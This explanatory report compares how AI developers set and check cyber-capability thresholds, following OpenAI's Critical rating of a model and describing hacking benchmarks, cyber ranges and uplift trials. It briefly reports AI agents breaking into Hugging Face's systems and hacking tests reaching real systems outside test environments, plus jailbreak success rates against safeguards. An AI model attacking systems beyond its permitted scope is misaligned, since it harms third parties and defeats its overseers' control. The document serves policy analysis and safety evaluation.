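# Who sets and checks cyber-risk thresholds for frontier AI models, and what follows when developers disagree

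## What is a cyber-capability threshold, and what would regulating one mean?

A cyber-capability threshold is a stated level of hacking ability in an AI model at which its developer or a government requires particular restrictions or protections. Developers write most of these thresholds and mostly decide for themselves whether a model has reached one. In spring 2026, this arrangement led two American AI companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, to opposite decisions about models that did about equally well in the British government's hacking tests. Anthropic gave only vetted users access to its model, Claude Mythos Preview, while OpenAI put its own, GPT-5.5, on sale. Hospitals and banks had no common rule for determining which company had judged the danger correctly.

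### The vocabulary

Both were frontier models, meaning that they were among the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. The worry about such models is uplift, the extra ability a model gives an attacker beyond what other available tools already give. A model's uplift shrinks once a free tool can do the same job, even if the model itself stays the same. Uplift also comes in degrees, and nobody has defined how much uplift matters. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body to which both companies belong, notes that its members set their thresholds at "significant", "meaningful" or "material" uplift, and that each developer has to judge how much that is.

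Safeguards are measures that limit misuse. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, run classifiers (programs that screen what users ask and what the model answers), check who holds an account and monitor usage. These measures sometimes fail. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025), in an update to the *International AI Safety Report*, collected developers' own figures for models released between April 2024 and July 2025. In these figures, attackers who had ten tries at getting past a model's defences with specially written inputs succeeded about half the time. Residual risk is the risk that remains once safeguards are in place.

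A developer's safety framework is a standing policy that states its capability thresholds, how it tests for them and what it will do when a model reaches one. At least 12 companies had such a framework by November 2025. A system card is released with a particular model and describes how the developer tested that model and what risks the developer found.

### If a model can do X, the developer does Y

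Most safety frameworks rest on if-then commitments, which Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) describes. The developer commits in advance to having protections Y in place if a model has capability X, and to delaying release or even further development until those protections are ready. For cyber risk, a developer might commit to selling a model only to customers it has vetted if the model can break into a well-defended company network with no human help.

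For such a promise to work, a developer has to pick the tripwire, decide which protections go with it, and find tests that show how near a model is to it. These tests usually set a task easier than the real attack people fear, so a model's failure is reassuring, but its success is only weak evidence that it could carry out the attack. Carnegie Endowment's paper therefore recommends a buffer, with the protections starting when test results come close to the tripwire. The paper also explains why this kind of promise caught on. People who expect dangerous models next year and people who never expect them can sign the same promise, because it requires little beyond the testing if the danger never arrives.

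People care about harm, but the promise is tied to capability mostly because capability is easier to measure, as *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) points out. A tester can watch a model attempt a break-in but can't observe next year's crime figures. The Frontier Model Forum ranks the options similarly. Training compute is the easiest to measure but a poor guide to danger, estimated risk is the most direct guide but the hardest to measure, and capability sits in between.

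*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) observes that most risks vary continuously, while thresholds set discrete boundaries. That observation concerns which companies a law should cover, but it also describes a drawback of cyber thresholds, since a model just under one is hardly safer than a model just over it.

### Three judgements behind one release

A score on a hacking test does not tell a developer whether to release the model. The developer has to make three judgements, and public argument often runs them together:

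- Capability: what can the model do?
- Harm: how much damage would it cause with the safeguards in place?
- Release: is making it available worth that damage?

Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, give a formula for the harm judgement. In simplified form it reads:

extra harm = s × (N₁ × P₁ × h₁ − N₀ × P₀ × h₀)

N is the number of attempted attacks in a year, P is the chance that an attempt succeeds, and h is the damage from each success. Values marked 1 assume that attackers have the model, and values marked 0 assume that they do not. Exposure, s, equals 1 when the public can use the model through the developer's servers and falls below 1 when the developer restricts access. It can rise above 1 for an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download, because users can remove the safeguards.

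Suppose two developers, Alder and Birch, have models that each get through the same simulated company network in three of ten attempts. They agree on how capable the models are. They also agree that criminals without such a model attempt a certain kind of break-in 10,000 times a year, succeed 2% of the time and do $1 million of damage per success, or $200 million a year in total. If the public could use the model without special safeguards, both developers would expect 20,000 attempts a year and a 5% success rate. Annual damage would then be $1 billion, an increase of $800 million.

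Alder and Birch ran the same test and got the same score, but their estimates of the remaining harm differ by a factor of ten. Alder thinks its filters and account checks would prevent only half of the added harm (s = 0.5), which leaves $400 million. Birch believes its own would prevent 95% (s = 0.05), which leaves $40 million.

Suppose an auditor then examines both sets of safeguards and settles on $40 million for each company. Alder may still hold its model back because it thinks a few hundred vetted security firms can do most of the useful repair work, while Birch may sell because it expects thousands of small businesses with no security staff to use its model to fix their systems. A hacking test can't settle this disagreement, because it is about who benefits and how much loss is tolerable.

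The harm judgement is less certain for real models than in the example. Anterola and colleagues start from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. On their central assumptions, a developer would have to cut exposure to about 1.5% of its level under ordinary public access to keep the added harm from a model like Claude Mythos Preview below $1 billion a year. They do not claim that any existing safeguards achieve this. They assumed, rather than measured, the attack volumes, success rates and exposure values behind the 1.5% figure, which they offer as something for auditors to test against. Whether a model stays below a harm threshold does seem to depend heavily on how well its safeguards work, and outsiders know little about that.

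Developers place their thresholds at different stages of this reasoning. As Anterola and colleagues read them, OpenAI's cyber thresholds depend on what a model can do, while Google DeepMind's depend on the additional harm to expect. The same model could therefore cross OpenAI's threshold but not Google DeepMind's, even if both companies applied their policies correctly.

### What "regulated" could mean

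People who ask whether anyone regulates these thresholds may mean different things. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) quotes a list of the conventional tools of regulation: written requirements, monitoring for compliance and penalties for violations. For AI models, it helps to divide monitoring into running a hacking test and checking someone else's test, because the two jobs need different access. That gives four functions, and a different body can hold each of them.

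| Function | Fully self-reported | Fully external |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the threshold | The developer chooses the level and the wording | A legislature or regulator sets one level for all developers |
| Running the test | The developer's staff use their own tests | A government institute or independent laboratory tests the model |
| Verifying the result | Outsiders read the system card and take it on trust | An auditor inspects the test records and the safeguards |
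| Enforcing a consequence | The developer restricts or delays its own release | An authority can fine the developer or stop the release |

Few proposals fit wholly in either column. In the two described here, the government delegates some of the detailed work but keeps some control over the outcome. Under the scheme in *From Principles to Rules* (2024), the law would state only a broad duty, such as reducing risks to an acceptable level. Developers would work out how to meet it, regulators would watch them closely, and independent bodies would test the models and check the developers' claims. Under the private-governance proposal, private organisations write the standards and conduct the audits, while a government licenses them and reviews their work.

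Some mixtures are weaker than they look. California's SB 53, according to Anterola and colleagues, penalises a developer only for failing to follow its own framework. The company therefore decides what the state can enforce, and if it fears the penalty, it could respond by promising less. A threshold can also be checkable without being enforceable. Anterola and colleagues propose a minimum threshold for all developers, based on a shared test in a simulated network, and describe it as "verifiable now but not yet enforceable". Outsiders could already run the test, but nobody would be required to act on the result.

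Verification also includes checking the harm judgement, not only the hacking test. For that, an auditor would need to know how often the developer's identity checks let the wrong person through, how often users evade the monitoring or talk the model out of its refusals, and how easily a thief could take over a vetted customer's account or steal the model. The company holds almost all of that evidence. An outside body that can test the model but cannot see these records can verify little beyond the capability judgement.

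### Why hacking ability is a hard thing to regulate

The standard example of an if-then commitment concerns chemical and biological weapons, where a developer can block a great deal while inconveniencing relatively few legitimate users. Blocking cyber capabilities would affect more legitimate users, because defenders need much the same skills as attackers. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes how Big Sleep, an AI agent built by Google, found a critical flaw in a widely used database program. The model does the same work whether the person using it reports such a flaw, which helps to get it fixed, or keeps it secret. A flaw kept secret is a zero-day, meaning that the people who could repair it don't know about it, and it may give the person who found it a way into every system that runs the program.

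A developer that tells its model to refuse everything to do with hacking will therefore turn away many of the people who protect networks. Bengio and colleagues warn that overly aggressive safeguards can hamper defenders. Such safeguards may hinder defenders more than attackers. An attacker whom one company refuses can switch to an open-weight model and run it offline, where no developer can monitor its use. A hospital's security team cannot switch as easily, because it needs tools of proven reliability and there is still no standard way to assure the quality of AI tools. This is a good argument against blunt refusals but a weaker one against restricting access to vetted users, which keeps the capability available to at least some defenders, though someone then has to choose which ones.

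The harm a given skill does also depends on how quickly flaws are repaired. Once an attacker can find a flaw, it remains dangerous until a defender finds it, the software's maintainers write a patch, and the affected organisations install it. A model can greatly speed up the finding without speeding up the patching or installation. Anterola and colleagues cite an automated system called TitanCA that found 203 confirmed zero-days in open-source software. Those discoveries help defenders only if maintainers can deal with the reports before somebody else finds the same flaws.

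The same model may be tolerable if defenders patch vulnerabilities within days but dangerous if they take months. A threshold based only on a model's ability doesn't account for this, and it also becomes outdated. The Frontier Model Forum says that what counts as an advanced capability today may later become common defensive practice.

The if-then format also may not suit every kind of cyber risk. The Carnegie Endowment's paper acknowledges that such commitments fit a small number of discrete catastrophes better than risks that build up over many smaller incidents. Cyber harm takes both forms. An attack that shuts down a power grid is a discrete catastrophe, but a million slightly more effective frauds and ransomware attacks might cost more in total without any one of them resembling the event a threshold was meant to prevent. The Frontier Model Forum lists as an open question whether uplift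 should count when it adds up across many novices, or only when it lets a single actor cause enormous harm.

### Who does what at present

Developers write nearly all the cyber thresholds that govern releases. The main exception is the classified threshold the United States government applies under Executive Order 14409. Developers also run most of the tests, but government institutes, especially Britain's, and some private evaluators test certain models too.

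In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues reported that outside assessments of whether developers keep to their frameworks remained limited, and that there were no standardised external audits. Federal review in the United States is formally voluntary. The European Union and some American states have binding laws, but in July 2026 Anterola and colleagues found no instrument that would hold every developer to the same cyber threshold. When two developers disagree about how much harm a model would do, each therefore acts on its own judgement, and the people who run the world's computer systems have to deal with the consequences of both decisions.

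## Where do developers set their own cyber thresholds?

A developer's cyber threshold is usually a sentence or two in its safety framework. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) compared the frameworks of companies that had signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, a set of voluntary pledges from a 2024 summit in Seoul. Eight had described a level of hacking ability, or a kind of attack, that would call for extra measures. Four others (xAI, Cohere, Naver and Nvidia) had not. OpenAI's framework has two such levels, and OpenAI has since applied both to its own models, so its wording needs the closest reading.

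### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two cyber levels, High and Critical. The wording dates from April 2025, and OpenAI was still using it in September 2026.

A model reaches High if it "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations". It might do this by automating whole attacks on "reasonably hardened" targets, meaning systems set up to resist intruders, or by automating the discovery and exploitation of flaws that matter in real operations.

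There are also two ways to reach Critical. The model can find zero-days and write working exploits (code that turns a flaw into a break-in) "of all severity levels" for "many hardened real-world critical systems", without human intervention. Or, given only a general goal, it can invent a new kind of attack on a hardened target and carry it out from start to finish.

The High level is mainly a condition on release. At this level, OpenAI must protect the model against theft and have safeguards against misuse in place before outsiders can use it. It also needs protection against the model misbehaving on its own before its staff use the model on a large scale. At Critical, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security standards suited to that level, even if it never plans to sell the model.

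OpenAI sets test scores in advance that suggest a threshold may be near, but it decides whether a model has reached either level by making what it calls a holistic judgement on all the evidence. Staff report the results to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI's own leaders, which can find that the model has crossed the threshold, find that it has not, or ask for deeper research. The group then makes a recommendation, which OpenAI's leadership accepts or rejects, and a committee of the board oversees the process. The group may consult outside experts, but they have no vote.

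OpenAI has also described its High level in different words. When it announced that it was planning as though each new model could reach High, it described the level as the ability to build working zero-day exploits against well-defended systems, or to "meaningfully assist" with complex, stealthy intrusions into companies or industrial sites. Assisting with an intrusion sounds like a lower bar than automating one.

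A third version appeared in May 2026 in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union. It sorts cyber capability into three tiers. The middle tier combines the High wording with "substantial capability uplift to small organizations", which adds an assumed attacker that the original lacks. The top tier repeats the Critical wording almost exactly but uses a different definition of serious harm. The *Preparedness Framework* covers harm on the scale of thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, while the *Frontier Governance Framework* includes a single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses. When it published the new document, OpenAI (2026) said that the *Preparedness Framework* "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks.

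### What the other companies wrote

Google DeepMind has a single cyber level, which a model reaches if it gives "sufficient uplift with high impact cyber attacks for additional expected harm at severe scale". A model reaches Amazon's threshold if it would give "material uplift" that enables a moderately skilled person, roughly someone with an undergraduate's knowledge of hacking, to discover valuable new flaws and automate their exploitation. Amazon counts only help beyond what other publicly available research and tools provide.

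Microsoft has four levels, and the upper two depend mostly on how little skill a user would need to become dangerous with the model's help. Meta defines its thresholds by outcomes: the automated takeover of a well-protected corporate network, the automated discovery and exploitation of critical zero-days in popular software, and fraud on a scale that causes widespread economic damage. Two smaller companies, G42 and Magic, also have thresholds. G42, based in the United Arab Emirates, has a short one about automating powerful attacks. Magic, an American start-up that builds coding models, has the most quantitative one, which includes a test of whether the model cuts an expert attacker's cost of finding new zero-days by a factor of at least ten.

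Anthropic's position is less clear. Version 2.2 of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, described an ability to "significantly enhance or automate sophisticated destructive cyber attacks". Jackson and colleagues list no risk level for this ability. They also note that Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework, which has risk tiers for AI-enabled hacking, does not explicitly link those tiers to thresholds. On that evidence, Anthropic had described the ability it was worried about but had no formal cyber threshold like OpenAI's, where reaching a stated level brings a stated response. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 and dropped an earlier pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate.

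xAI had thresholds only for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. For cyber misuse it relied on what it called a "basic refusal policy", and it planned to publish further thresholds later.

The table compares the wording as it stood in January 2026.

| Developer and level | Skill of the assumed attacker | Autonomy | Hardness of the target | Scale of harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Not stated | Automates whole attacks, or the finding and exploiting of flaws | "Reasonably hardened" for whole attacks | Not in the threshold itself |
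| OpenAI, Critical | Not stated | No human intervention, or only a general goal from a human | Hardened, and "many" critical systems for zero-days | Not in the threshold itself |
| Google DeepMind, cyber uplift level 1 | Not stated | Not required | Not stated | Extra expected harm at "severe scale" |
| Anthropic, policy version 2.2 | Not stated | "Enhance or automate" | Not stated | "Destructive" attacks |
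| Amazon, Critical | Moderate, about undergraduate level | Automates the development and use of exploits | Not stated | Not stated |
| Microsoft, High | Low to medium | Not required | Not stated | "Highly disruptive or destructive" attacks |
| Microsoft, Critical | Low, or expert with ample resources | Not required | Hardened, for the expert only | Not stated |
| Meta, three outcomes | Not stated | Automated | Fully patched networks, popular software with good protections | Widespread economic damage, for fraud only |
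| G42 | Not stated | Automated | "Unsecured or secured" | "Critical damage" |
| Magic | Expert, or talented undergraduate with three months and $1 million of computing | Not required | Critical infrastructure, in some of its tests | Not stated |
| xAI | No cyber threshold | | | |

When companies name an attacker in their thresholds, it is usually an amateur or someone with moderate skills. The Frontier Model Forum notes that frameworks generally leave out the most skilled and best-funded hackers, such as state-backed groups, although these attackers may be able to do the most harm. A model that let such a group work three times faster might not cross a threshold based on how much it helps beginners.

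Autonomy matters most in OpenAI's Critical level, while Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Magic don't require it. Anthropic's threshold mentions automation but doesn't require it either. A human can still direct every step of an "enhanced" attack, so a model that only speeds up experts could meet the threshold.

How hardened a target is would be a useful measure, but people don't agree on what "hardened" means. Meta comes closest to a standard an outsider could check, since it gives full patching and multi-factor login as examples of good protection. OpenAI's framework uses "hardened" and "reasonably hardened" without listing examples. The Frontier Model Forum says there is limited agreement even on what counts as a security "best practice".

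The scale of harm is the vaguest of the four. Google DeepMind's threshold depends on it almost entirely but doesn't define how much harm counts as severe. Jackson and colleagues complain more broadly that industry thresholds typically aren't grounded in specific threat models. A threat model is an account of who would attack whom, by what steps, and where an AI model would help. Without one, it's hard to explain why a threshold sits at one level of ability rather than a slightly lower one.

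Developers also differ in what they require when a model crosses a threshold. Among members of the Frontier Model Forum, which include most of the large American developers, crossing one can lead to more testing, additional safeguards, or limits on development or release.

Jackson and colleagues' comparison includes no Chinese companies, so it leaves out DeepSeek and Alibaba, which make some of the leading open-weight models. However, the comparison started from the companies that had signed the Seoul pledges, so it could have missed a threshold that another company published. Meta is the clearest case of a company that has released major open-weight models and has a detailed cyber threshold. Meta has to apply the threshold before it releases such a model, because it can't take back copies that people have already downloaded.

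### One model under every framework

Suppose a developer has trained a model called Rowan that can find and exploit flaws in well-defended software but needs a human to choose its targets. Has Rowan crossed a threshold?

At OpenAI, Rowan would almost certainly reach High, because one route to High requires only that a model automate the discovery and exploitation of important flaws, whoever picks the target. Critical is less clear, because it depends on whether choosing a target counts as human intervention. OpenAI's practice suggests that it doesn't. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test in which staff chose the software to attack, gave the model the goal, and then supervised without offering ideas. OpenAI concluded that Astra had reached Critical. Whether Rowan reached Critical would therefore depend on whether it could attack "many" critical systems at every level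 of severity, and the framework gives no number for "many".

Rowan easily fits Anthropic's January wording, which lists finding new chains of zero-day exploits as an example and doesn't require full automation. It is less clear what would have followed from that.

Amazon's threshold depends more on the user than on the model. If someone with undergraduate-level knowledge could choose a worthwhile target and get a valuable new exploit from Rowan, the model crosses the threshold. If only an expert could choose targets well enough to get useful results, it probably doesn't. Amazon could also decide that Rowan doesn't cross the threshold if a free tool already does the same job. Microsoft would also consider the user's skill. It could rate Rowan Critical if the model enabled a low-skilled person to find and exploit major vulnerabilities, and only High if the user needed somewhat more skill.

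Meta would have to check Rowan's speed and cost. Its zero-day scenario requires a model to find and exploit flaws that would take teams of human experts a month or more to find, on average, and to do so either quickly or for much less than the service costs on the black market. Rowan might meet that description, but it would not meet Meta's network-takeover outcome unless it could also move through a company's systems and steal or lock up data, which is a different skill from breaking one piece of software. Magic would also need a cost estimate, to see whether Rowan makes zero-days ten times cheaper for an expert.

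Rowan would cross G42's threshold if its attacks counted as "powerful" operations and could do critical damage. Google DeepMind could not tell from this description whether Rowan crossed its threshold. It would first need to estimate the extra harm, as Alder and Birch did, and then decide whether that harm was severe. xAI's January framework had no threshold that Rowan could cross.

A fairly exact description of what Rowan can do is enough to show that it reaches OpenAI's High level and falls within Anthropic's wording. The other companies would also need facts about users, costs or damage, and a hacking test provides few of these.

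### OpenAI judges its own models

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, in February 2026. It treated the model as High in cybersecurity as a precaution, the first time it had done so in that category, and the release later led to a legal complaint. According to the *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI has treated models as over a threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence that they were. This is cautious, because a mistake leads to unnecessary safeguards rather than missing ones, but it makes the label less informative. "Treated as High" can mean that OpenAI found the ability or only that it could not rule it out.

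On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out the higher level, Critical, for Astra, which it had not yet released. It had reached that conclusion the night before, based on evaluations from the previous few days. OpenAI said it was moving work on Astra into more isolated environments, restricting the model's access to networks and tools, and strengthening the encryption of its weights. It also paused internal activities that did not yet meet the new requirements.

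OpenAI already had another reason to slow down. In July, its AI agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a hacking evaluation. Astra wasn't involved. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for good results, on the latest models the company intended to release. Its largest planned run of this kind was still on hold. OpenAI had also expanded its monitoring. If an alert suggested that a model had crossed an important security boundary, staff were expected to pause the work unless they could establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. OpenAI estimated that the monitoring added about 20% to the computing cost of the activity it covered.

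On 1 September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* named Astra as the company's first Critical model. OpenAI relied heavily on assessments by its own experts, in which Astra found previously unknown flaws (zero-days) in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system and turned them into working attacks. Irregular, an outside security laboratory, also tested Astra. According to OpenAI's system card, Astra found zero-days in browsers and phones in those tests but did not successfully attack a fully hardened target. Both findings can be true because the targets differed. But an assessor who counted only what Irregular called "fully hardened" targets as hardened would have had weaker grounds for calling Astra Critical.

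Two days later OpenAI began releasing Astra to the public despite its Critical rating. The framework allows this once the Safety Advisory Group is confident that safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm and the leadership approves. eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra* reported that the standard version refuses advanced hacking tasks, including writing proof-of-concept exploits. At first only a small group of testers could use Astra for advanced security work, and other defenders were to get access later through a programme called Daybreak Blue. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported OpenAI's warning that the safeguards might also interrupt legitimate work, some of it unrelated to security.

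In November, OpenAI gave the same rating to GPT-6 Cyber, a more specialised model. NDTV's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber With 'Critical' Cybersecurity Rating* describes the model as built to find and exploit flaws, and says OpenAI released it only to selected, vetted customers. Together, the two releases show that OpenAI now uses the Critical rating to decide how much protection a model needs, then decides separately who may use which of the model's abilities.

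### Did OpenAI follow its own rule?

The framework required OpenAI to halt development at the Critical level until it had specified suitable safeguards and security standards. OpenAI paused only the work on Astra that fell short of its new controls, and continued smaller-scale training under stricter ones. On 28 August, four days before it announced the Critical rating, it restarted its large training run.

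This may still have complied with the framework. The halt applies to a model that has reached Critical, and until 1 September OpenAI's public position was that Astra might have reached it. The halt also ends once OpenAI has specified the right standards, and OpenAI judges whether they are right. *Path to Astra* sets out two broad requirements for models at this level. Safeguards must stop malicious users from carrying out the most serious attacks, and they must quickly detect and contain harmful actions the model takes on its own. The post does not give the date OpenAI adopted these as its Critical standard.

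In February, OpenAI treated "we cannot rule it out" as a reason to apply the requirements for the High level. If it had done the same at Critical, the halt would have begun by 7 August unless the standards already existed. OpenAI did impose much stricter controls that day, but that is not the same as a halt. Its posts don't make clear whether the company thought the halt had begun, or when it ended.

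OpenAI does not appear to have amended its framework before declaring Astra Critical. In the April 2025 version, OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the document "before reaching such a level with any model". On 18 August 2026 it wrote that it "will evolve" the framework, which Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported as a rewrite in progress. Two weeks later OpenAI declared Astra Critical under the old wording. This broke no rule, because OpenAI had stated an expectation rather than a promise, but the company reached its first Critical model without the update that was supposed to prepare it.

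It's also unclear who made the decision. Under the framework, the Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation, the leadership decides, and the board's committee oversees the decision. OpenAI's announcements attribute the finding only to the company and don't say what the group recommended, whether anyone disagreed, or whether the leadership changed anything.

*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 version, welcomed the framework's clearer structure and its attention to models misbehaving inside the company. But it objected that the sections on safeguards didn't say how confident OpenAI had to be that the safeguards worked, and concluded that the framework "isn't much of a commitment". The later release of Astra depended on that kind of judgement. OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of the disallowed requests in a set of tests designed to get past its defences,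 compared with 59% for the previous model. That's a large improvement, and OpenAI has further protections behind the refusals, but the framework gives no figure for judging whether 91.5% is enough.

### How independent reviewers scored the frameworks

OpenAI's framework is not unusually loose by industry standards. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) assessed 12 companies' frameworks for SaferAI, an AI risk management organisation, in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. They used 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and responds to risks, and who inside the company is responsible. The reviewers scored every company on every criterion and gave supporting quotations and their reasoning for each of the 780 scores.

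Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%, with a median of 18%. A company that matched the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%.

| Area | Best existing practice combined | Median company |
|---|---|---|
| Governance: who decides and who checks | 75% | 20% |
| Treatment: what the company does about risks | 54% | 21% |
| Identification: which risks it looks for | 47% | 16% |
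| Analysis and evaluation: how it sets and applies thresholds | 39% | 17% |

Thresholds fall in the area where even the best practice scored lowest. No company reached 25% on defining its risk tolerance, the likelihood and severity of harm it is prepared to accept. Many thresholds relied on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable condition, as in Google DeepMind's "severe scale". The reviewers suggest that companies can copy governance from older industries, but that methods for analysing risks from frontier AI may still need to be invented.

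They also found that companies kept a lot of discretion over major steps such as pausing development. Most used phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate" about these steps, and it was often unclear who had the final say or could veto a decision. Companies tended, as OpenAI did for its Critical threshold, to promise that they would develop protections later instead of specifying them in advance. Several measured their own risk against their competitors'. Independent checks inside the companies were rare. Seven of the 12 scored zero on internal audit, and the median score for having a dedicated executive in charge of risk was also zero.

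Stelling and colleagues concluded that the frameworks work better as internal tools than as a way for outsiders to hold companies to account. The Astra episode supports this conclusion. OpenAI's framework led to pauses and expensive controls in August, but it was much less useful to outsiders who wanted to know whether the company had kept its commitments.

The percentages have several limitations. The reviewers scored written commitments, and a company may do more or less than it has written down. They checked whether a commitment was present rather than how good it was, and they acknowledge that scoring involved subjective judgement. The criteria come from an earlier proposal by Siméon Campos and others. Campos also co-wrote the assessment, so the team was partly measuring companies against its own idea of good practice. That idea draws on industries with decades of accidents to learn from,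 and the reviewers say low scores may be natural in such a young field. The scores also predate Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite of its policy.

The rankings also don't measure cyber thresholds specifically. Anthropic's framework ranked best overall, but its cyber commitment was one of the least definite among the large developers. Someone comparing companies on hacking risk would learn more from the wording of their thresholds than from the rankings.

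### Why developers say they should judge

The most obvious practical reason for developers to do this work themselves is access. A fair test of what attackers might achieve needs more than the version on sale. OpenAI aims to test at the highest settings, with the best available tools and a version of the model that rarely refuses. An outsider with an ordinary account might mistake refusals for inability. At OpenAI's Critical level, the requirements begin during development, when outsiders have the model only if the company provides it.

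Assessing a model also takes expertise. In the browser test, Astra first succeeded after 29 hours, but experts at OpenAI later found that the version it had attacked lacked some of the public release's protections. They had Astra adapt the attack to the public release, which took another 12 hours. A less skilled assessor could have stopped at the first success and reported a stronger result than the evidence supported.

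Developers can also act quickly. OpenAI issued public warnings and added new controls within days of getting new test results. If a regulator had needed weeks to convene a panel, Astra would have kept running under the old controls in the meantime. OpenAI also argues that it needs automated tests to keep up with its more frequent model releases.

These are good reasons for developers to run tests and act quickly on the results, but weaker reasons for giving them the last word. A company can give outsiders access to its models, as OpenAI did when it let Irregular test Astra and gave SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, a version that did not refuse biological questions. Irregular's work also shows that some of the expertise exists outside the developers. Speed matters more when a company has to contain a model in its own laboratory than when it is deciding whether to sell one. Nearly four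 weeks passed between OpenAI's first warning about Astra and the model's release, which is enough time for somebody else to examine at least part of the evidence.

Developers can also point out that OpenAI rated its own model, Astra, as Critical, which brought delays, extra computing costs and restrictions that annoyed paying customers. This is evidence that a company's self-assessment can go against its short-term interests. But outsiders are most likely to hear about cases like this one, because a developer that decides a model has stayed below a threshold has no new restrictions to explain, and outsiders have less reason to ask how close the decision was.

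## How is cyber capability tested, and why do results leave room for disagreement?

A developer's claim that its model has stayed below a cyber threshold depends on tests, and some tests resemble a real attack much more than others. Realistic tests are expensive, so testers run them fewer times and get noisier results than they do from cheap tests, which are less like the attacks people fear.

### Four kinds of test

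The cheapest tests use isolated tasks. Some are questions about security, and others are capture-the-flag challenges, in which the model has to break into a small, self-contained system and retrieve a hidden piece of text, the flag. Amazon used both in *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier* (2025), alongside studies with human experts. A pass shows that a model has a particular skill, such as reverse engineering (working out what a program does without its source code), but not that it could choose a target or move through a network undetected. The person who writes a challenge also knows it has a solution, whereas a real attacker doesn't know whether there is a way in.

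Testers get closer to real attacks by using flaws from real software. The CyberGym benchmark gives the model a description of each of 1,507 past flaws, and the model has to make the program crash. ExploitBench uses 41 flaws in V8, a widely used JavaScript engine, and gives more credit for greater control over the program. Most of the roughly fifteen benchmarks that the research group Epoch AI reviewed in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) measure this skill of writing exploits. If the testers have already described the flaw, a pass doesn't show that the model could have found it. Finding flaws is harder to score, because nobody knows how many a real program contains.

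A cyber range is a simulated computer network on which a model attempts a multi-step attack. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that tested Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, built one called The Last Ones. According to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), the model must explore a company network, steal passwords and other credentials, and move from machine to machine to steal data from a protected database. The attack has 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours.

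A pass on a cyber range shows that a model can sustain a long attack without help. But AISI's ranges have no active defenders, and models aren't penalized for actions that would set off alarms in a real company. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* by AISI therefore claims only that the model can attack small, weakly defended networks once someone has given it access. OpenAI's High threshold mentions "reasonably hardened" targets, so a pass on these ranges doesn't show that a model meets that part of the threshold. In 2026, some hacking tests also reached real systems outside the test environment, as Tom's Guide reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*.

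Controlled trials with human users come closest to measuring uplift. Researchers give one group the model and another only ordinary tools, then compare the results. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) compares trials about chemical, biological and similar weapons rather than hacking, but two of them show how much the setting matters. In one, done entirely on computers, novices with AI models were about four times as accurate on biology tasks as those without them. In the other, 153 novices worked in a real laboratory, and the researchers found no significant improvement on their main measure, though AI helped modestly with some intermediate steps. The trials used different models and tasks, so the setting may not explain the whole difference.

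A hacking trial of this kind could test how much a model helps people at a given level of skill, which Amazon's and Microsoft's thresholds both depend on. Such a trial would also have suited a threshold that OpenAI has since dropped. OpenAI's 2023 draft framework suggested that a model might be high-risk if it more than doubled an operator's productivity on key hacking tasks, according to Jackson and colleagues, who could not find out why the measure was dropped. Even a good trial can understate the danger, because volunteers with a few hours or days may do worse than a criminal who has months.

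### What AISI found

AISI's isolated challenges come in four levels of difficulty. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, GPT-5.5 succeeded in 71.4% of its attempts at expert level and Claude Mythos Preview in 68.6%, a gap within the margin of error. OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.4, succeeded in 52.4%.

AISI says it averaged five runs per model on these harder tasks. The published percentages are consistent with 105 attempts per model, or five runs on each of 21 tasks. If that is the right count, GPT-5.5 succeeded 75 times and Mythos Preview 72 times. A simple 95% margin of error would then be about nine percentage points either way for each model, and wider if a model tends to pass or fail the same task every time. AISI had earlier reported 73% for Mythos Preview at this level, so the gap between its two scores for Mythos Preview is larger than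 the gap between the two models.

AISI ran The Last Ones ten times with each model. It published more results in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* after receiving a newer version of Mythos Preview.

| Test | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview, first version tested | Mythos Preview, newer version |
|---|---|---|---|
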